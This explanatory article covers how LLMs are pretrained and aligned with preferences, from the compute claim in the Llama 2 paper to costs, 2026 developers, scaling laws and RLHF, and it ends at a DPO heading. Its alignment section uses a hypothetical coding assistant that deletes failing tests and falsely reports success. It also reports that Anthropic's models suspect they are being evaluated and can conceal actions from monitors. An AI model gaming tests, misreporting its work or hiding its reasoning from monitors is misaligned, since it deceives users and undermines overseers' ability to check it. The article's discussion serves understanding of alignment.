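# Pretraining and preference alignment of language models: why a simple recipe has few frontier developers

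## The recipe, the claim about it and the developers of 2026

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues a piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, which developers make in two broad stages. They train the network to predict the next bit of text across an enormous collection of documents, then adjust it until it gives the kind of answer that people prefer. In July 2023 Meta published a family of LLMs for download, with a long paper on how it had made them, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The paper's introduction calls the training method simple and says in the same sentence that "high computational requirements have limited the development of LLMs to a few players".

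That sentence makes three claims, and any of them could be wrong while the others are right. If the method is simple, a competent team should be able to reproduce it from public descriptions. If compute (the amount of calculation that training takes) is what limits development, a team with enough chips should succeed, and a team without them should fail however good its data and staff are. Whether the developers are few can be checked by counting them, though the count depends on what one calls a developer. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for newcomers to the field, also traces almost all LLMs of that year to large, well-funded technology companies, but attributes this to their access to data as well as to specialised hardware.

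### The recipe

Training starts with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The network is an auto-regressive transformer, which computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens before it. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion of them. In pretraining, the developer runs the corpus through the network in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly so that the tokens that really came next get a higher probability. This is called self-supervision, because the text itself supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it. The result is a base model, which continues documents fluently but does not reliably respond to a question with an answer. All training after pretraining is called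 post-training. Meta's team first trained the base model on written examples of prompts and good responses, then used preference alignment, which trains a model to give the answers that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. Their method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

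The recipe is simple enough to describe in a paragraph. In *LLaMA-2 from the Ground Up*, Wolfe describes pretraining as a fairly standard process that all LLMs share, and infers that differences between base models come largely from the quality and amount of their data. Carrying out the recipe is harder. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats next-token training as an ordinary optimisation problem, but explains that training at scale needs large distributed systems and can become highly unstable as networks grow, so engineers often have to modify the architecture.

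The Llama 2 paper is also a poor guide to pretraining, the stage that matters most for raw capability. Nathan Lambert, who reviewed the paper on its release in his newsletter Interconnects, noted that most of it covers evaluation and fine-tuning rather than what he called the "dark magic" of making a great base model. Touvron and colleagues describe their corpus only as a new mix of publicly available data, so a team repeating the pretraining would have to assemble its own 2 trillion tokens and guess at the proportions of the mix.

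Developers still use the two stages of 2023, but they have since added to the recipe. In December 2026 OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* described reasoning models as central to the previous two years' improvements in capability. These models write out long intermediate work before they answer, and developers train them largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, as it can in mathematics and code.

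### What the compute came to

Engineers count compute in FLOP (single floating-point operations, such as one multiplication), and the total for a training run grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Compute is usually billed in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Touvron and colleagues report 3.3 million GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips for pretraining the Llama 2 family, with 184,320 hours for the model of 7 billion parameters and 1,720,320 for the model of 70 billion. On a cluster of 1,000 chips, that is about eight days for the small model and ten weeks for the large one. The 3.3 million hours cover the final training runs for the released models and one model that Meta held back, but not the earlier experiments.

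Compute may not have been the main expense in training Llama 2. Lambert estimated that the human comparisons for RLHF cost Meta $8 million or more at market rates, though the number is rough, since the summary of the same post still gives about $25 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, all of the pretraining would have cost less than $7 million. On those assumptions, Meta paid at least as much for the comparisons as for the final pretraining runs, and a team with free chips would still have faced a large bill. By contrast, *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey from the same month as Llama 2, assigns the vast majority of training costs to pretraining.

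### Two meanings of "developer"

"Developer" can broadly mean anyone who can train a working chat model or, more narrowly, anyone who can train a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability at a given date. The accuracy of the Llama 2 claim depends heavily on which meaning is used.

The broad reading was already doubtful when Touvron and colleagues wrote it. Their next sentence lists public releases (BLOOM, Falcon and Meta's own first LLaMA) that matched closed models such as GPT-3, and their benchmark tables add models from MosaicML. They thought these releases lacked the heavy preference tuning that made ChatGPT or Claude usable as products. By 2026 the broad reading is false. At the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining the smallest Llama 2 model costs under $400,000, which many universities and mid-sized companies could afford.

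A developer in the broad sense can also skip pretraining by taking an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and doing only the post-training. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, Cognition, which makes coding tools, built SWE-2.1 this way, applying reinforcement learning to an open-weight base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lambert estimated in 2023 that one to three people could release a good instruction-following model, but that RLHF in Meta's style needed at least six to ten. Another shortcut is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Meta trained its small Muse Ember with the help of the larger Muse Wonder Full. Meta probably used distillation to do this.

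Llama 2 itself was a good chat model but not a frontier model when Meta published it in July 2023, even though Meta had thousands of chips and a big team. On MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 against 86.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4; on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, it scored 29.9 against 67.0. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged the large gap. IBM seems to have noticed the difficulty with the claim, since its *What is Llama 2?* narrows "LLMs" to "cutting-edge LLMs" and adds that compute has "largely" limited their development.

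With that narrowing, the part about numbers holds up well. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a page that the research institute kept current through November 2026, credits a handful of companies and laboratories with the most powerful systems in the world. The compute behind them has moved far beyond the scale of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the chip generation after the A100, and covers everything a developer runs: research, training and the serving of users. For the end of 2025 its median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. The ranges are wide, and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap. Still, a fleet of OpenAI's size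 gets through 3.3 million chip-hours in under two hours. (The comparison is only one of scale: nobody could spread a single training run over all those chips.)

### The developers in December 2026

The table sorts developers by what they publish and how capable their models are. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose makers also publish the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

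| Group | Developer | Latest model or series |
|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier developers | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) |
| | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 November 2026) |
| | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November 2026); Gemini 4 Neon (18 November 2026) |
| | Meta | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full (12 October 2026) |
| | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 |
| Open-weight developers close behind | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 |
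| | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash |
| | Moonshot AI | Kimi series |
| Makers of fully open models | Allen Institute for AI | OLMo series |
| | Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus series |
| | EleutherAI | Pythia series |

The companies' own announcements support most of the first group. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its new frontier model and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work. Google's entry lists two models because its newest is not its strongest. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced Carbon, which Google calls its strongest model, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Google added Neon eight days later. The evidence for Grok 4.7 is weaker, a passing mention in CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*.

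Closed developers differ in what they offer outsiders. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Meta, which made the 2023 claim, has changed its approach most since then and is now among the few players the claim described. It offered the weights of Llama 2 for download, but not on fully open terms. As Lambert pointed out, it released neither the reward models nor the preference data, and its licence excluded products with 700 million or more monthly users. Meta launched *Muse Wonder* (2026) through a programming interface, which lets customers send prompts to a model that stays on the company's servers.

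Among open-weight models, Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3 highest on its index of cyber capabilities, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic-language survey of the month's releases, picks out DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash for its ratio of price to performance. Alibaba is hard to classify because TecAdmin reports that its Qwen4-Max of 16 November is closed, but gives no rating that places it level with the American flagships. The fully open group consists of research bodies rather than sellers of chat products.

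Epoch AI counts six leading AI firms in China, which together with its five American developers makes eleven, and not all of them are at the frontier. This count alone cannot show that compute limits the number of frontier developers, because a company that can pay for a million chips can also buy data and hire experienced staff.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Touvron and colleagues use "alignment" for the second stage of the recipe, which trains a model to match the preferences people state when they compare its answers. In AI safety, the word usually has a more demanding meaning. An aligned system reliably does what its developers and users intend, even in untested situations and when nobody is checking. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program that fails its tests, and the assistant deletes the failing tests and reports success. A rater who reads only the report may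 well prefer it to an honest account of a half-finished repair, even though the assistant did not do what the user intended.

Preference alignment directly targets only raters' preferences, because it trains the model to raise their predicted approval of answers they can see. This can also improve some other qualities, since raters tend to favour answers that follow the instructions, and Meta gave its raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and for safety. But the score does not cover what the model would do elsewhere. Meta's safety evaluation had the same limit, because human raters judged only responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Touvron and colleagues cautioned that the prompts were limited, that the guidelines and raters were subjective, and that the testing was only in English.

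Three years later, the difference between the meanings has practical consequences for Anthropic. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* relays, in Macedonian, the company's statement at the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that these models express suspicion that they are being evaluated more often than any of its other recent models do. This makes it harder to judge how they will behave in real use. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.2 better than earlier Claude models at concealment in several tests, especially when its reasoning was hidden from monitors. It still considered the absolute level low enough to support its claim that monitoring would catch harmful actions in high-stakes settings. High approval from raters would not settle either question, because raters see only the answers a model gives under observation.

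Touvron and colleagues also complained in the introduction to *Llama 2* that the preference-tuning of closed products is costly, opaque and hard to reproduce, which holds back alignment research in the wider community. By releasing Llama 2-Chat, Meta gave outsiders a preference-tuned model to examine and retrain, which helps directly with alignment in the first sense. Its value for alignment in the second sense depends on whether a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 fails in the same ways as a frontier model does.

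## How pretraining works and what it costs to run

Pretraining repeats one short procedure several hundred thousand times, and nearly all of its cost comes from the repetition. The run behind Olmo 3 32B (November 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model, is unusually easy to follow because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and logs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also reports how fast the chips ran and for how many days, so a reader can check the cost.

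### One training step

A training step begins with text cut into tokens. To build the vocabulary, developers usually run a program that starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. Common words end up as one token and rare names as several. Vocabularies have grown since Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model from the Italian company Engineering Group, lists 131,084 tokens for that model and 201,088 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

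The model then looks up a vector for each token, which in Olmo 3 32B is a list of 5,120 numbers, and passes the vectors through 64 layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, using matrices of parameters. It multiplies the query at one position by the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. In "The bridge was closed because it had cracked", the layer might give "bridge" the most weight when processing "it". The second part, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately.

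No position can use later tokens, because they include the one being predicted. One pass over a sequence of 8,192 tokens therefore yields a separate prediction at every position. To reduce computation, Ettinger and colleagues limited three out of every four layers to looking back 4,096 tokens.

At the end, the network computes one score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the network gave to the tokens that really came next:

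L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of predicted tokens, and p is the probability of the true token xₜ given the tokens before it. Suppose a text starts with "Water" and continues with the three tokens "boils", "at" and "100".

| True next token | Probability from the network | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| boils | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The three values add up to 4.61, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.54. An untrained network that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5.

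Training uses calculus to lower the loss. For each output score, the slope of the loss at that position is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the true one. At the last position, the true token "100" has a slope of −0.90, so raising its score lowers the loss. If "room" had a probability of 0.30, its slope would be +0.30, and lowering its score would lower the loss. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first to calculate a slope for every parameter. Together, these slopes are called the gradient. The developer's program then moves each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its slope, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. If later updates raised the three probabilities to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.16, the loss would drop to 1.30.

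For Olmo 3 32B, each step covered 1,024 sequences, or about 8.4 million tokens. At that size, 5.5 trillion tokens make roughly 656,000 steps.

### Choosing the text

The document itself supplied the right answer, "100", so more text means more training examples. People could not write anywhere near 5.5 trillion labels by hand.

People still choose the training text. Ettinger and colleagues document their choices, unlike Meta with Llama 2. They began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then scored the rest for quality using a classifier trained on collections of questions, answers and chats as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones. The best pages went into the corpus up to seven times.

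The team set the proportions by training many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes and fitting a formula that predicted how any mix would score. About 76% of the tokens in the final corpus come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code.

### Counting the compute

Engineers estimate the compute needed to train a transformer with N parameters on D tokens as C ≈ 6ND. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, splits the 6 into 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for each token. The backward pass takes twice as much compute because it calculates two sets of gradients, one for the parameters and one to pass back to the previous layer.

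The rule is an approximation. *ScAn-Bench* uses a longer formula, with an attention term that grows with sequence length. For Olmo 3 32B, that term would add about 17% if every layer used full attention, but some layers restrict attention, so the increase is smaller. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of AI training, puts the true multiplier between 5 and 8.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. EngGPT2 has 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, and it trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, which gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Ciarfaglia and colleagues instead multiplied chip-hours by measured speed and got 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP for pretraining, only about a fifth more.

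Regulators use the same arithmetic. *Thomson* (2026) explains in its compliance estimate that developers can count compute for the EU AI Act from either hardware use or 6ND, and that stricter duties begin at 10^25 FLOP.

### How large a model, on how much text?

The rule does not determine how to divide a budget between N and D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power law as parameters, data or compute grow (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020). With enough data, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, so doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%. For compute divided optimally, the exponent is about −0.05, so a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute should have a loss about 12% higher. That gap can still matter a great deal in use, because loss averages over every token, including the many easy ones.

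Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.4 times the parameters but less than twice the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They attributed the disagreement largely to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched its decline to the length of each run, which made short runs look less effective than they could be.

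Hoffmann's team at DeepMind then tested the prediction with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about as much compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5 on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. Ettinger and colleagues still use it as a unit, describing their small test runs, at 100 tokens per parameter, as "5x Chinchilla".

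Olmo 3 32B was trained on about 172 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model of about 94 billion parameters on 1.9 trillion tokens. Other developers use much higher ratios. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one of the models that *ÜberWeb* (2026) compares, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. That run took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Olmo 3 32B's pretraining, though the model is a quarter of the size.

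The main reason is probably the cost of use. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, but a developer also pays every time someone uses the model. Processing a token takes about 2N FLOP, so the 94-billion-parameter alternative would need three times as much compute per token as Olmo 3 32B. By the same arithmetic, the compute spent on use exceeds the compute spent on training once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For a popular chat product, the savings from running a smaller model soon cover the cost of its extra training. A small model also fits on cheaper machines, which matters when people download the weights. Closed frontier developers rarely publish N or D, so it is hard to know how far they depart from 20 tokens per parameter.

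### Midtraining and long-context extension

Touvron and colleagues pretrained Llama 2 in a single stage. Many developers now add two short stages before post-training, which keep the next-token objective but use different training text.

Midtraining uses a small, carefully chosen corpus while the learning rate falls towards zero. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total. About 28% came from selected web pages, 20% from code and 19% from synthetic mathematics. The rest included question-and-answer pairs, worked reasoning, instructions and PDFs. A good collection of a billion tokens would make up only 0.02% of the pretraining corpus, too little to have much effect, but it makes up 1% of the midtraining corpus.

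To choose the sources, the team first ran short trials. In each one, they continued training a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source and 5 billion from the web, then compared the result with a run on web text alone. They ran 80 of these trials on 25 mathematics sources. They then tested promising sources in full-length trials, where gains in one subject often came with losses in another. Compared with the final mix, a mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored higher in mathematics (60.8 versus 57.3) but lower on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology (69.6 versus 77.4).

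The effect of the stage was large. On the team's combined mathematics tests, Olmo 3 32B went from 48.4 after pretraining to 69.7 after midtraining, and on code from 29.8 to 39.7. (Part of this came from running midtraining twice with different random seeds and averaging the parameters. The separate runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics.)

Some of the gain probably comes from training on problems similar to those in the tests. One data source consists of 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark that counts toward the mathematics score. The team found whole test sets inside popular public datasets and removed copied test questions, but similar problems remained.

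Midtraining also uses text generated by other models, so pretraining doesn't rely only on existing text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated some of the reasoning examples, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages. Training on the output of these stronger models is distillation, and Olmo 3's budget doesn't include the compute used to develop them.

Long-context extension teaches the model to handle longer inputs. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling a sequence's length roughly quadruples the attention computation. Developers therefore pretrain on short sequences and lengthen them at the end. Olmo 3's sequences grew from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, and the 32B model trained on another 100 billion tokens in this stage. The network marks positions by rotating the query and key vectors, and the YaRN method rescales these rotations to cover the longer sequences.

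Only 34% of the tokens came from long documents. In an early trial, raising the share to 66% lowered scores on ordinary short tasks by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points at 34%. Even at 34%, the finished 32B model's mathematics score fell from 69.7 to 61.4 over this stage. On RULER, a test of finding and counting things in long inputs, the model scored 96.1 at about 4,000 tokens and 79.7 at about 65,000.

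Developers have not settled on one procedure. Ettinger and colleagues list extension stages that range from under 20 billion to 840 billion tokens. Meta extended Llama 3.1 before midtraining, as Engineering Group did with EngGPT2, while Alibaba extended Qwen3 afterwards. The objective is as simple as it was in 2023, but developers now rely on a good deal of trial and error to choose the text and its order.

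### The bill for Olmo 3 32B

For the main pretraining stage, the compute rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training Llama 2's largest model took a similar amount, 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that Ettinger and colleagues used. The table starts from that limit and ends with the full cost, at the team's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

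| Basis of the sum | H100 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip at its peak speed | 297,000 | $0.6 million |
| The reported 1,960 tokens per second per GPU | 780,000 | $1.6 million |
| The reported schedule: 512 GPUs for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 | 977,000 | $2.0 million |
| All 1,024 GPUs for the whole 56 days | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |

The first jump is due to utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed used for the model's own calculations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, since they have to combine their gradients after every step. Ettinger and colleagues report 41% utilisation, compared with the 38% implied by the table, probably because they also count the attention calculations that 6ND omits. Llama 2's published GPU-hours imply about 43% for its 70-billion-parameter model, so good utilisation was possible in 2023 too.

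The actual schedule took another 197,000 GPU-hours beyond what the measured speed implies, a quarter more. Ettinger and colleagues explain that their durations include restarts after crashes and other engineering problems that slowed the run. They also improved the software during some runs and reported the speed at the end of each stage, so earlier steps may have been slower. Their figures do not separate the two causes. Each chip processed about 1,560 tokens a second, averaged over the whole schedule.

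The last row covers the full 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model. It adds 61,000 GPU-hours for midtraining and long-context extension and 221,000 for nine days of post-training. The remaining 117,000 are for the half of the cluster that the main run did not use in its first 9.5 days, which the price still includes. The price excludes the later Olmo 3.1 models and most of the research behind the recipe, which the team developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

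Engineering Group paid far more per unit of compute. Training EngGPT2 took about 250,000 hours on A100s, an older chip, and cost €500,000 for 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is more than three times as many chip-hours per FLOP as Olmo 3 used in total. Utilisation averaged 21% in pretraining, 14% in the long-context stage and 8% in midtraining. The older chips account for much of the difference, and mixture-of-experts models like EngGPT2 are harder to run efficiently. Still, teams with the same budget in dollars or GPU-hours can get different amounts of training, so if compute is what limits developers, engineering is part of that limit.

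### From Olmo 3 to the frontier

Epoch AI lists the training run for SpaceXAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 470 times the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. If each chip ran at the same average rate as in Olmo's pretraining, the Grok 4 run would take about 460 million H100-hours and cost about $930 million at $2 per H100-hour. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need a little over six months.

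The same calculation gives a cost of about $39 million for GPT-4, the frontier model of early 2023. It uses an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, which rates the estimate as low in precision. Many companies could raise $39 million but few could spend $930 million on one run, so compute is a much weaker barrier to reproducing an old frontier model than to training a new one.

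These figures have wide margins of error. When developers publish too little information, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 is more reliable because it is based on training time, hardware and the company's statements.

Informal estimates for newer models run higher. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, based on the hardware a company could have used. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s or their equivalent would deliver 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, assuming an 8-bit number format, which doubles the chip's peak speed. At $2 an hour each, those chips would cost about $880 million, less than the sum for Grok 4 despite more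 than twice the compute. The assumed number format can therefore change the cost estimate as much as assumptions about the model.

The calculation for Grok 4 also treats all of its compute as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own training text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, another through a reference copy of the model, and then an ordinary training update, for a total of 10 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 in pretraining. Generation also leaves chips idle, and Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured utilisation well below 10% throughout post-training. If much of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning, the real number of GPU-hours was probably higher than 460 million.

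Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because chips have improved. Training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI expects that to end around 2027. A team planning a run of more than roughly nine months would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer who wants to keep increasing compute at the same rate will need to use even more chips at once, which favours companies that already own many.

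An accurate price for the final training run still leaves out staff, data, failed runs and earlier experiments. Those experiments can raise the total compute used to develop a model even when the final run uses less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for its development overall.

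## How a pretrained model is aligned with preferences

However much a developer spends on pretraining, the result is a base model, which continues text. If a user types "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may answer the question. It may also add "What is the capital of Austria?" and a dozen more, because such questions often appear in quizzes, or continue with a forum reply that wrongly names Sydney. Each is a reasonable prediction of what comes next on a web page. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't give it as the answer half of the time.

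In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues measured how much post-training matters to users. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 175 billion parameters, and post-trained it into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. On the kinds of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. A few worked examples at the start of the prompt often improve a base model's answers, but even when GPT-3 had that help, raters preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Raters even preferred an InstructGPT of 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

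### Training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of post-training, trains the base model on prompts paired with good answers. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, but computed only on the answer's tokens. Touvron and colleagues used 27,540 examples for Llama 2-Chat, and Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Two passes over the Llama 2-Chat examples in batches of 64 take at most about 860 updates, compared with roughly 500,000 in pretraining. This is too little training to add much knowledge, so SFT mainly teaches the model to respond to a question with an answer, which the base model could already do some of the time.

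Touvron and colleagues got better results when they set aside millions of examples from public datasets and used a much smaller number of higher-quality examples written to their own standard. They also found that examples from different vendors led to markedly different models. When they compared 180 of the human answers with the fine-tuned model's answers, the model's were often just as good, so they moved their annotation budget to preference comparisons.

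SFT can also improve a model only so far. Meta's team observed, in a passage that Interconnects highlighted in its review, that a model trained on written examples learns the annotators' poor answers along with their good ones, and that the best annotators' writing limits how good it can get. Judging is easier than writing, so someone who could not write a decent poem can often tell which of two poems is better.

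### Turning comparisons into a score

To collect comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, Meta asked each annotator to write a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and pick one. The annotator also marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* that they cost $8 million, which is roughly $5.60 per comparison.

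A reward model turns these choices into a score. It is a copy of the chat model with a different last layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

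If the rater did choose y₁, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives times for soft and hard eggs and scores 1.2, while the other digresses into breeds of hen and scores 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, the model assigns a probability of 0.69 to a rater preferring the first answer. The loss is 0.37 if the rater does prefer it and 1.17 if the rater picks the second. In the second case, the update pushes the scores towards each other much harder than it would have pushed them apart in the first. Adding 10 to both scores would not affect the probability or the loss, since the comparisons contain no information about how good either answer is in absolute terms.

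Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin from the difference, using a larger margin when the rater had called one answer significantly better. With a margin of 1, the egg example would have a loss of 0.80 even though the model ranked the answers correctly, so training would keep increasing the difference.

Meta's helpfulness reward model correctly predicted the raters' choices in 63.2% of held-out comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy was 80.7% on pairs where the rater had marked one response as significantly better, and 54.7% on the closest pairs. Some of the error comes from disagreement among raters. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and no reward model can predict a choice on which people are evenly divided.

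Meta trained a second reward model for safety, because a detailed answer to a dangerous request can be both helpful and unsafe. The training program used the safety score for prompts that the team had tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

### Maximising the reward, minus a penalty

Reinforcement learning now trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref for the same probability in a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The objective is to maximise

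E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model moves away from the frozen copy. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Without the penalty, the model could drift to answers unlike any that the raters had compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, because without it the model would earn the highest average reward by always giving the single top-scoring answer. Meta's team set β at 0.005 for its two larger models (34 and 70 billion parameters) and 0.01 for the two smaller ones. The average answer in its comparisons had 234 tokens. If training had made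 each of those tokens 1.5 times as probable, the logarithms of those ratios would add up to about 95, and multiplying by β would give a penalty of 0.47 for the largest model. The team had rescaled the rewards to a standard spread, so a penalty of that size is noticeable but far from prohibitive.

The usual algorithm in 2023 was proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update makes tokens more probable in answers that scored higher than expected and less probable in those that scored lower. Another network, the value function, learns to predict the expected score. PPO also limits how much each update can change a token's probability. Touvron and colleagues ran 200 to 400 rounds of 512 answers. Each round took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the whole stage took 18 to 37 hours.

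Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, mostly with a simpler method called rejection sampling, and added PPO only for the last. In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model is fine-tuned on those as in SFT. Meta sampled only from the largest model and trained the smaller ones on its best answers, so most of the family learned by distillation. At first, each version was trained only on answers from the one before. The third version got worse at writing rhymes, and Meta fixed this by bringing back top answers from earlier rounds.

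The weekly comparisons mattered here too, because as the chat model improved, its answers moved away from those the reward model had learned from. Meta therefore collected new comparisons on the latest version before each round of training. This makes RLHF hard to copy from a description, because a team needs paid raters throughout the project as well as a dataset at the beginning.

### Direct preference optimization

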